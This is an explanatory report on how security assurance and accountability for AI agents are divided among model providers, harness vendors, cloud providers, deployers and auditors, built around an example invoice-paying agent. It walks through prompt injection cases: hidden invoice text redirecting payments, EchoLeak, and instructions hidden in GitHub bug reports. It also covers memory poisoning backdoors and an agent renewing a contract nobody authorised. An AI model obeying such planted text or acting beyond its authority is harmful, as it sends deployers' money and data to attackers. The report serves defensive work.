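# Auditors, infrastructure providers and platform vendors in the security assurance of AI agents

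## What has to be assured in an AI agent, and who takes part

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal with some autonomy. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search records and make payments. Because an agent acts on other systems, a security failure can cause it to transfer money or data before anyone reads its output. Security assurance is any activity that gives outsiders justified confidence in a claim about an agent, for example that an attacker cannot use it to steal from its owner.

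Assurance is harder to organise for agents than for most software because different companies control the parts. For example, a manufacturer might buy an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, compares them with the purchase order and schedules a payment. One company trained the language model, and a second runs the cloud servers. A third sells the harness, which is the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tool calls and sequence of steps. A fourth makes the connector through which the agent reads and writes the accounting records. The manufacturer supplies the data, sets the permissions and loses the money if a payment goes to the wrong account.

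### The parts of an agent

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) came out of a workshop that the science funder Schmidt Sciences held with the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report defines an agent for security purposes as a "compound system with interconnected elements" that includes at least one language model and typically has some autonomy, memory and tools. It rejects a definition based on behaviour such as planning and remembering, because that would also cover a program that learns to play Atari games, which poses quite different risks. Under the report's definition, an analyst examines each element and then the connections between them, since the security of the whole depends on both.

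In the invoice agent, the model interprets the document and proposes the next step. The harness turns that proposal into a tool call and passes the result back to the model. The accounting connector and the email reader are tools. Memory holds what the agent keeps between invoices, such as a note that a supplier usually bills in euros. The execution environment consists of the servers, accounts and network permissions that the other components use.

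These parts fail in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, separates the model and harness, whose failures are probabilistic and hard to predict, from the execution environment and tool access, where conventional fixed rules work well. The agent's boundary is also unclear. An incoming invoice, for example, comes from outside the agent, but its wording affects what the agent does next. Nichols et al. suggest drawing several nested boundaries, each with its own level of trust.

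### Three ways to attack it

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the agent reads works as an instruction and changes what the agent does. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out sensitive data with no action by the user. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for runtime defences, describes the version that matters most for the manufacturer, in which hidden text in an ordinary-looking invoice causes the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's.

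*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so programmers can keep the two apart. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize certain text, or they can mark the invoice as untrusted, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

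Memory poisoning puts false or hostile content into the information an agent stores for later. Its effects can outlast the conversation in which it happened. In AgentPoison, an experiment that Lotfi and Karim cite, attackers planted a backdoor by altering less than 0.1% of the entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base, without changing the agent's ordinary behaviour.

Tool compromise means that a tool the agent relies on becomes malicious, either because an attacker takes it over or because its maker planned this from the start. The email tool postmark-mcp worked correctly for fifteen releases, and a review of any of them would have found nothing wrong. Then a single added line began copying every outgoing email to an attacker, and the tool reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

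### What a sandbox can limit

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Later in 2026, The Decoder reported that no attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after fifteen attempts, down from 5.5% for the preceding model, Opus 4.8.

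A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat compared results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

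*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed rule can solve the problem. Its example is an email that requests a refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent often cannot check. A rule that ignores such claims will block honest requests, while one that accepts them will let forged ones through. In tests against an email assistant, 96.7% of attacks of this kind succeeded, compared with less than 1% of fixed attacks. The argument is informal, and it is weakest where the agent can verify the claim elsewhere. The invoice agent, for example, could check every bank account against a supplier register that no sender of invoices can edit.

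For these reasons security engineers try to limit what a deceived agent can do. One way is to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that does little harm in a tight sandbox could leak data or change systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored passwords. The restriction works because it is enforced outside the model, where text in an invoice cannot alter it. David C recommends that when a model processes content from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's level.

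A sandbox can prevent the invoice agent from sending the supplier register to an unknown server, but it cannot prevent a payment to the wrong account if making payments is the agent's job. That requires other controls, such as a spending limit or a person who confirms each new bank account, and these depend on the harness, the connector and the manufacturer's own procedures.

### Audit assumptions that fail

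In an ordinary security audit, the auditor assumes that a system which behaved well last month will do so this month. Nichols and colleagues list stable behaviour among the assumptions that agents are likely to break, along with fixed boundaries, a human in the loop and reliable logs.

An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody touches its code. A small change to the model's parameters may cause a large change in what the agent does, and the agent's memory grows with use. Checking actions one at a time can also miss violations. Lotfi and Karim describe a clinical agent that breaks a rule about total observation time, with no attacker involved, by speeding up several patient discharges that are each justified on their own.

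The boundary of what has to be assured changes when suppliers change an agent's parts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that models, tools, prompt templates and guardrails may come from separate companies that update them on their own schedules. An auditor's list of components may therefore be out of date within a few months. A compromise in one part also spreads to the systems that depend on it.

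Human review is often less thorough than it appears. An agent can issue thousands of tool calls while a person looks at a handful of decisions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight. A test in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on that approval. A banking agent received an invoice with a note meant to redirect the payment. In one run, the agent selected the attacker's chosen recipient and a payment method, then stopped to ask for confirmation because its instructions required it. The test ended there, without a transaction, so it counted as a failed attack. A buyer who saw only the score would not learn that the agent had already picked the wrong payee. *GreyZone* itself cautions that a negative result does not show that an agent is secure.

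Logs written by the agent are a problem because they may differ from what it did, and an attacker who controls the agent may be able to alter them. Nichols and colleagues therefore want the harness to write the logs and sign them with a key that the agent cannot reach. The resulting record is reliable but often too long for anyone to read, and summaries by a language model tend to be unreliable. This arrangement also leaves the harness vendor in control of the evidence about its own product, which is one reason to seek separate evidence from the hardware.

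### The parties

Five kinds of company supply or operate an agent, and three more judge it or bear some of the risk. An infrastructure provider supplies computing, hosting, identity or logging. A platform vendor's product hosts agents or their tools, and the vendor decides which ones to admit. The deployer uses the agent on its own data and systems. In the invoice example, the platform vendor is the company that sells the harness, and the deployer is the manufacturer.

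| Party | What it controls | What it can observe | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, model versions, built-in refusals | Requests to its service, as far as contracts allow | Many customers for one model, with little liability for what they build |
| Infrastructure provider | Servers, isolation, accounts | Which software runs and where its traffic goes | Steady demand and a clear limit to its responsibility |
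| Platform vendor | The harness or directory, and admission to it | Prompts and tool calls inside its product | A wide choice of tools and few public failures |
| Tool provider | The tool's code and updates | The calls it receives, without the reasons for them | Quick admission to many platforms |
| Deployer | Data, permissions, approval steps | Business results, and the logs that suppliers share | Cheap, correct work and someone to answer for losses |
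| Auditor | Its tests and its opinion | Whatever the client shows it, plus its own test results | Fees, a good name and often the client's repeat business |
| Accreditor | Recognition of auditors | Auditors' methods and files, rarely the agent itself | Public trust in its approval |
| Insurer | The price and terms of cover | Application forms, audit reports, past claims | Losses it can predict and price |

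One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 widely used agents and found that this is unusual. Nearly all of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so most of their makers rely on another company's model. HubSpot, for instance, lets business customers build agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. The Index calls the result a "joint product" which neither side fully controls or sees.

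When several parties share control of an AI agent, each can easily blame the others after a loss. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes how responsibility can spread across providers, developers, tool vendors and operators until nobody can answer for the outcome. Industry groups have responded with matrices that assign responsibility for each layer to a party.

### Assurance, audit, certification, accreditation and attestation

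An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria by someone other than the party examined. It is one form of assurance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two more sharply, borrowing from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also looks at how the company produces them. In their scheme, an audit concentrates on an AI system's outcomes, usually takes place after deployment and looks for violations. Assurance also covers the development process, continues through the system's life and aims at improvement. As they acknowledge, other researchers use "audit" for all of this, so a buyer can learn little from a report's label about what the examiner did.

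Kim and colleagues use "third party" to mean assessors outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, so a separate department of the same company could qualify. Their definition does not specify who pays for the assessment.

Certification is a formal statement, valid for a set period, that something meets a standard. Accreditation is a higher body's recognition that an auditor is competent and impartial. Standard processes for training and accrediting AI auditors are still at an early stage.

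"Attestation" has two unrelated meanings. An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion on an organisation's description of the controls on its systems, such as the SOC 2 reports that software companies often show to customers. Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it. The manufacturer might receive a SOC 2 report from the harness vendor and a remote attestation from the cloud provider, but neither shows by itself whether a forged invoice can redirect a payment.

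The documents companies publish tend to cover general controls. In the Index, which covers public information up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents, with SOC 2 and the ISO security standards among the common ones. They found third-party testing for only 3 agents and agent-specific safety documentation for only 4. They warn that documents about the underlying model alone may give buyers false assurance.

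### What the buyer of the invoice agent needs to know

The manufacturer needs to know whether the agent will pay only what the company owes, to the right accounts, even when a stranger wrote the invoice. It also needs to know whether the agent will still do so after the next update, and whether it could tell from the records what went wrong if the agent did not.

The model provider can report how often its model follows injected instructions, but it has not tested this harness with this connector, and the results for Opus 4.6 show how much that rate depends on the setting. The cloud provider can show that the expected software ran in isolation, but that software may still have paid a thief. The harness vendor sees each prompt and tool call, but it did not train the model and does not know which suppliers the manufacturer owes. The connector's maker cannot tell a fraudulent payment order from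 a legitimate one, because both arrive with valid credentials. The manufacturer knows its suppliers but cannot inspect the model or the connector's code.

Collecting a certificate from each company would not be enough to assure the whole agent. Engineers who verify a system in pieces often use assume-guarantee reasoning. Each piece comes with a guarantee that holds as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions, and the engineers check that the guarantees together satisfy all the assumptions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) explains why this fails for teams of separately certified agents, and the same difficulty affects the parts of a single agent. The method relies on deterministic behaviour, but a language model can give different outputs for identical messages, so each guarantee holds at best with some probability. If part *i* fails on at most a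 fraction δᵢ of invoices, the share of invoices on which at least one part fails can be as high as the sum of the δᵢ. With five parts that each work 99% of the time, at least one part could therefore fail on up to 5% of invoices. The rate could be higher under attack, because this estimate assumes ordinary invoices and an attacker will look for ones on which a part fails.

Nichols and colleagues consider it an open research problem to determine whether an agent is trustworthy, even with complete access to its code and model weights. Someone still has to test the assembled agent in its actual setting and repeat the tests when a part changes. The manufacturer could do this itself, hire an auditor or rely on a vendor's approval. In each case, somebody must set the criteria, obtain evidence from the other companies, pay for the examination and have the power to withdraw approval.

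## Dividing responsibility by layer: the CoSAI and Cloud Security Alliance frameworks

Companies that moved their software to the cloud had a simpler version of the manufacturer's problem. When data leaked from a rented server, the provider and the customer could each blame the other. The industry settled on a shared responsibility model, which Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* summarizes. The provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers. The customer secures what it puts in the cloud, including its data, accounts and settings. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare infrastructure looks after nearly everything on it, while one that buys finished software mostly decides who may use it and with what data.

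That model divides responsibility between two parties, but the invoice agent involves five. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas agents distribute authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the model chose the payment, the harness carried it out and the manufacturer's permissions allowed it.

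The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for securing agents among developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, users, and the third parties that agents deal with. Developers should anticipate how others will deploy their models. Deployers should isolate the agent, restrict its access and monitor it, while users decide how much access to grant. Third parties, such as merchants and websites, may be able to detect the limits of an agent's authority. The Forum does not say who is responsible when two of these parties neglect the same precaution. Two other organisations published more precise divisions in 2026.

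### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's governing board approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May. The framework has five layers. The top layer, business and usage, covers company policy, staff training and legal compliance. Below it, the information layer covers the data the system uses. The application layer contains the agent's own software and its connections to tools, and the platform layer runs the agent and serves the model. The bottom layer covers the model's training and supply.

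CoSAI assigns the work in these layers to eight "personas", or roles, and one company can fill several:

- model providers
- data providers
- companies that serve models to users
- AI platform providers, which include cloud companies
- agentic platform and framework providers
- application developers
- the people who govern AI inside an organisation
- users

In the invoice example, the harness vendor is both the agentic platform provider and the application developer, and the connector's maker has no role of its own. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, so the harness vendor is accountable for a connector that another company wrote.

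The central rule is that each component and each activity should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do some of the work. For identity and access management, for example, the cloud provider is "responsible" (it does the work), but the deployer is "accountable" (it answers for the result). The rule addresses a weakness in looser schemes, where two parties can perform the same task and each may leave it to the other. Google, for instance, lists both model creators and model consumers as parties that can test a model against hostile inputs.

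Accountability moves when the customer buys a different kind of service. The table combines several of CoSAI's assignments.

| Component | Finished software | Platform for building agents | Rented infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application safety systems, such as filters | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Basic instructions to the agent | Application developer | Customer | Customer |
| Documents the agent retrieves | Application developer | Shared | Customer |
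| Prompts for planning and tool calls | Application developer | Agentic platform provider | Customer |
| Safety prompts built into the model | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

If the manufacturer buys a finished invoice agent, the vendor is responsible for the filters that should catch a hostile invoice, but that responsibility falls to the manufacturer if its own staff build the agent on the vendor's platform. A buyer therefore needs to know which kind of service it has bought before it can interpret the rest of the framework.

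CoSAI does not apply its own rule consistently. On a platform service, accountability for retrieved documents is "shared". An emailed invoice fits that category best, but it could also count as user input, for which the customer is accountable under every kind of service. CoSAI's summary matrix also marks every layer of rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although its definitions of those terms are incompatible.

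A larger exception to the one-owner rule applies to the most autonomous agents. CoSAI grades autonomy from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or deployer is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or watches the work, the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, where people supervise the agent least, the agentic platform provider and the application developer share accountability. An invoice agent that pays routine bills alone and refers only exceptions to a person is at level 4.

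### The evidence each vendor should supply

CoSAI lists the evidence each provider should supply for its assigned responsibilities. A model provider should supply at least a model card (a description of the model's intended use and limits), documents on its training data, bias evaluations, a list of software components and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. A cloud provider should supply a SOC 2 report, a summary of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) and commitments on how it handles incidents. An agentic platform provider should supply a SOC 2 report and documents on how the agent behaves and how a person can override it. A company that sells finished AI software should supply all of this evidence for the parts it runs.

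Organisations should gather more evidence as agents become more autonomous. At levels 2 and 3, they should test the override every quarter. At levels 4 and 5, they should test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment, and keep full logs of the agent's actions. At level 5, they should also have testers attack the agent's decision limits at least quarterly.

The model provider's minimum evidence includes red-team results, but the agentic platform provider's does not. A platform vendor can therefore give the buyer of the invoice agent everything on its list without anyone having red-teamed the assembled agent. The vendors also write most of this evidence themselves.

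### The Cloud Security Alliance's five roles and the Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) starts from a list of safeguards and assigns owners to them. The Alliance is a non-profit whose earlier Cloud Controls Matrix does the same for cloud services. The current edition has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). One domain covers model security, and a separate control, AIS-15, covers prompt injection. A companion questionnaire has 320 questions for self-assessment or outside review, and companies can publish their answers in the Alliance's STAR registry.

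The matrix has five supply-chain roles. A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure, and a model provider develops the model. An orchestrated service provider offers the platform that connects models to a company's systems. An application provider builds the product, and the AI customer uses it and is responsible for controls within its own organisation. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* notes that some controls belong to one role and others are shared, so the Alliance does not follow CoSAI's one-owner rule. The matrix also has no separate role for the maker of a tool.

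The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released in June, extends the matrix to agents. The Alliance had designed the matrix for ordinary AI services, in which software does not delegate work to other software or use tools across company boundaries. The extension maps ownership of controls onto ten layers from a companion paper, the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026). Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover the agent's actions and the environment in which it acts, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

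The extension also introduces the Agent Owner, the entity with ultimate accountability for everything the agent does. The owner may hire other companies to run or secure the agent, but it cannot delegate this accountability. Its accountability extends to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent uses for part of a task. If the invoice agent passes scanned invoices to another company's sub-agent and the sub-agent misreads an amount, a chain of accountability connects that error to the invoice agent's owner.

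Under the two frameworks, different parties can be accountable for the same wrong payment. If the invoice agent is a finished product at level 3, CoSAI holds the harness vendor accountable for the agent's behaviour, as the application developer. The Alliance holds the Agent Owner accountable, most naturally the manufacturer, which put the agent to work. The vendor can change the software, whereas the manufacturer cannot inspect the model or rewrite the harness. But holding the manufacturer accountable gives an unpaid supplier a single party to approach.

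OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, agrees with the Alliance that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells both models and agent platforms, so this division suits it. The guide does give platform companies duties. A company that runs the harness is usually responsible for securing the service and keeping customers separate from one another, and if it stores a customer's passwords, it must protect them. The customer decides which data the agent may reach and which actions need approval.

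### A forged invoice, layer by layer

Suppose the manufacturer has bought the invoice agent as a finished product. An attacker sends an invoice that copies the design of a real supplier's invoices. A line of white text on a white background says that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the record before paying. The email reader extracts all the text, including the hidden line. The harness puts this text in the model's input, and the model proposes two tool calls, one to change the bank account and one to schedule the payment. The harness forwards both to the connector, which accepts them because the agent's credentials are valid, and the money goes to the attacker.

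The table follows the method CoSAI applies to its own example, a chatbot that leaks personal data. The last column is an inference from the Alliance's role definitions.

| Layer | What failed | Accountable under CoSAI's framework | Closest Cloud Security Alliance role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | No employee had to confirm a new bank account | Manufacturer | AI customer |
| Information | The agent could take bank details from incoming mail | Manufacturer | AI customer |
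| Application | No filter caught the hidden line, and invoice text could trigger a change to a supplier's record | Harness vendor, as application developer | Application provider |
| Platform | The software that runs the agent forwarded a tool call outside its task | Harness vendor, as agentic platform provider | Orchestrated service provider |
| Model | The model followed an instruction in the invoice | Model provider | Model provider |

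An RSA Conference article supports two of these inferences by assigning prompt filtering to the application provider and runtime guardrails to the orchestrated service provider. The cloud company is not in the table because its isolation did not fail, and the attack used a route the agent was supposed to have.

This exercise is useful for identifying what each party should repair, but it does not determine who bears the loss, because any one of several controls could have stopped the payment. It also sets no standard for deciding whether a party has done enough. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. If the provider had disclosed that 1% of such attacks succeed, the framework would not settle whether the provider had met those responsibilities.

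The result depends on who built the agent. If the manufacturer had assembled it on the vendor's platform, the application row would have moved to the manufacturer, and the platform row would have been harder to assign. CoSAI's description of roles gives the agentic platform provider primary responsibility for safety controls on tool use. Its table of components makes the application developer accountable for application safety systems, with the agentic provider only in a supporting role. The manufacturer and the vendor could therefore each cite a CoSAI passage that places responsibility on the other.

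To prove the harness vendor's two failures, the manufacturer would also need the vendor's own logs.

### Failures that come from the combination

A rule that gives every component one owner works best when a failure can be traced to a component. OpenAI describes an invoice agent whose failure cannot be traced this way. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it so that it can continue processing invoices. The vendor is on the approved list, the amount is within the limit and the payment tool works as intended, so every component permits the payment. No attacker is involved, yet the agent has entered into a contract that nobody authorised it to make.

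Dangerous combinations of tools raise the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum cites the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which together let an attacker steal data. The accounting connector might provide the first, the email reader the second and an email-sending tool the third. A reviewer who approved each tool separately could miss the danger. Reviewing every combination quickly becomes laborious, since ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

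A defender of the one-owner rule can reply that the combination is itself a component and needs an owner. CoSAI partly provides one by making the application developer accountable for the security of integrations. This works while the harness vendor chooses all the tools, but less well if the manufacturer later adds one or an update lets a read-only connector change records. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination and blocking such new actions until the owner has reviewed them. The Alliance's framework closes the gap in accountability by definition, because its Agent Owner always answers for the whole system, but naming an owner does not ensure that the owner learns when a connector changes.

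The rule is weakest when agents from different organisations deal with each other. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the second and third, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. If the manufacturer's agent and a supplier's billing agent settled disputed amounts by email, each agent could have an accountable owner while nobody governed the exchange between them.

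### Whether companies meet these duties

The most detailed evidence comes from tests of two commercial products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out with permission in 2025. The first product was an assistant that repairs bugs in software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone who can see a project may file a bug report, and the project's owner then tags the report to start the assistant. The testers used formatting that GitHub does not display to hide instructions in a report, so the owner would see an ordinary report while the assistant also read the hidden instructions. This let the testers run their own commands on the servers that hosted the assistant, and from there they reached storage with copies of other projects' code.

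The developers had relied on three protections. They treated the owner's tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", although the owner could not see the instructions. They kept lists of permitted and forbidden commands, but some permitted commands could launch others. They also relied on their cloud's existing security, but its monitoring did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

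In the second product, a platform for building agents, the developers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. But customers could not fix some of the weaknesses. The containers that ran their code had unrestricted internet access, and data from one session remained available in later ones.

Eykholt and colleagues tested only two products, and they had the first one's source code, although they think a determined attacker could have managed without it. The tests also predate both frameworks, so they cannot show whether a written division of duties would have helped. They do show developers passing security to users who could not provide it. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that typical developers have the expertise either, and want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes that a developer can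 add with a simple call. If they are right, naming an accountable developer will achieve little unless that developer also gets better tools.

Some vendors reject responsibility more openly. In the Security Boulevard article, a security company says it reported flaws in several AI products over six to eight months, and vendors almost always replied that the flaws were outside the scope of their security programmes. It adds that vendors often classify attacks as social engineering or user misuse. The article names no vendors and gives no counts, and the company has an interest in the subject. Still, the replies fit the consent argument that IBM's testers heard.

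Companies that deploy agents differ in which team they make responsible for agent access. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity management for agents. Asked who is mainly responsible for how agents log in and what they can reach, 28% of respondents named the security team, 21% development or engineering, and 19% IT. Only 9% reported no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives the sample as 228 professionals in January 2026. Most respondents could name an owner, so the figures do not support that article's claim that "at most companies, nobody knows" who owns agent access.

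Other survey results are more worrying. About 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and 33% did not know how often their agents' credentials change. An agent's owner on paper may therefore not exercise much control over it. For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely only on its providers' audits. Customers should conduct or commission an independent assessment of their own settings and use of AI at least once a year.

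### The EU AI Act's three roles

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility by law, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the Act applies to agents. The Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer. In the invoice example, these are the model company, the harness vendor and the manufacturer. Model providers must give information to the companies that build on their models, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The system provider carries the main duties for a high-risk system, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

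Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. These are safety components of regulated products, or systems for one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that pays suppliers probably falls outside both categories. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

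Under an amendment that EU lawmakers adopted in June 2026, a customer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's legal duties if the change makes the system high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A vendor can therefore avoid this work by ruling out such use, if it accepts losing the customers who want it.

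Gardhouse and colleagues identify two problems with the Act that also affect the voluntary frameworks. First, the Act assumes that deployers can manage risks using information from their suppliers, but a model provider cannot foresee every harness and set of tools that will be used with its model. Second, toolmakers are neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to obtain their cooperation. After an incident, the relevant facts may be spread across several companies, which makes it hard to establish the causal link that triggers a provider's duty to report.

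### How contracts or law could make a division bind

Neither CoSAI nor the Alliance can compel a company to accept the role its framework assigns. CoSAI says its framework defines who is accountable but leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and company policy. It advises organisations to include the responsibility matrix and remedies in their vendor contracts.

For the manufacturer, such a contract would name the accountable party for each component and list the evidence due each year. It could require notice before an update gives the agent new powers, and require the harness vendor to preserve and share its logs after a loss. It would also need to state who pays, because otherwise the manufacturer could prove that the vendor's filter failed and still have no agreed remedy.

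A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The manufacturer may have an agreement with the harness vendor but none with the model provider, so the vendor would have to obtain matching promises from its own suppliers. A small customer on standard terms may not be able to negotiate any of this.

Courts can impose responsibility without a framework. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The ruling placed the loss on the deployer, as the Agent Owner principle would. The deployer could try to recover the money from its vendor, but that depends on their contract.

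A legislature could also give a voluntary framework legal effect. The EU already does this with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Following the code is optional, but regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The Alliance's matrix would fit the Act only loosely. Bregkou reports the Alliance's own comparison, in which the Act fully covers 50 of the matrix's 247 control objectives and partly covers 112. It does not cover the other 85, many of which concern ordinary infrastructure security, such as encryption and data centre protection. A company could therefore comply with the Act and still lack about a third of the matrix's controls.

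## Evidence from the infrastructure: TRACE, remote attestation and agent identity

Even if the manufacturer's contract entitles it to the harness vendor's logs after a wrong payment, the vendor controls those logs and may owe compensation if they show that its filter failed. The connector's maker and the cloud provider write their own logs too, so most records of what an agent did come from a company under audit or its host. An auditor who wants stronger evidence depends on infrastructure providers, whose chips, logging services and identity systems can produce records that the vendor cannot secretly change.

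### What a prototype auditor could not confirm

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an automated auditor for agents that office workers build themselves. The idea came from the legal department of an aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent for sensitive work. Nobody could answer when someone asked how they would notice if the agent stopped working correctly.

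The prototype, published in July 2026, is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions. A user gives it a description of an agent, any available evidence about the agent's settings and, optionally, transcripts of the agent's work. The prototype lists what the agent depends on, works out the minimum conditions for relying on the agent and compares them with the evidence. Its instructions require it to separate confirmed findings from unknowns, so that it does not claim to have checked settings it never saw.

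Levy and Berger gave the auditor six scenarios. In four, the evidence was conclusive: a source document was missing, the output lacked a required field, a transcript contained a tool error, or the agent had no valid owner. In the fifth, the auditor could not tell whether the agent's sources were up to date, so it reported the agent's readiness as unknown. In the sixth, it had no access to the agent's private configuration, so it classed this as "not externally verifiable" and listed the evidence it would need.

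All six results matched what Levy and Berger had expected, but they wrote the scenarios themselves, so the test gives little indication of how often the auditor would be wrong about real agents. They also tested for breakdowns rather than attacks. Even a more capable auditor would have been stuck on the sixth scenario, because only the owner or the platform could supply the missing evidence. The prototype has the same problem, because its host offers no complete export of a custom GPT's configuration. Levy and Berger could therefore publish the auditor's instructions and results but not everything that affects its behaviour.

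An auditor of the invoice agent might learn from a transcript that the agent changed a supplier's bank account. The auditor would then have to ask the vendor which instructions and permissions applied at that moment, and the vendor could present a log it had corrected afterwards. A digital signature on the log would prevent this only if the signing key were out of the vendor's reach. AgenTrust, which develops the agent security gateway *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, points out that anyone who holds the key can rebuild a valid log after the fact.

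### Remote attestation, step by step

Many server processors now offer a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts this part of memory and shields it from the operating system and from whoever operates the machine. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, compares it to a sealed room. Remote attestation lets someone outside check which program is running in the room. It has four steps:

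1. The chip measures the software. As the program loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of the program.
2. The chip uses a private key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read. The chip maker publishes certificates that let anyone check signatures from this key.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, a random number the verifier has just sent and some extra data, such as the hash of a policy file. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement.
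4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, compares the hashes with approved values and confirms the random number.

The chip signs the triple (*H(P)*, *H(D)*, *n*), where *P* is the program, *D* is the policy file, *n* is the random number and *H* is the hash function. The verifier accepts the statement only if the signature is valid, both hashes are on its approved list and *n* is the number it sent.

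*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) mentions the internet standard for remote attestation, which defines three roles. The attester produces the statement, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party acts on the result. In the invoice example, the attester is the server that runs the vendor's software, and the relying party is the manufacturer. The verifier could be the auditor, the cloud provider or a specialist company.

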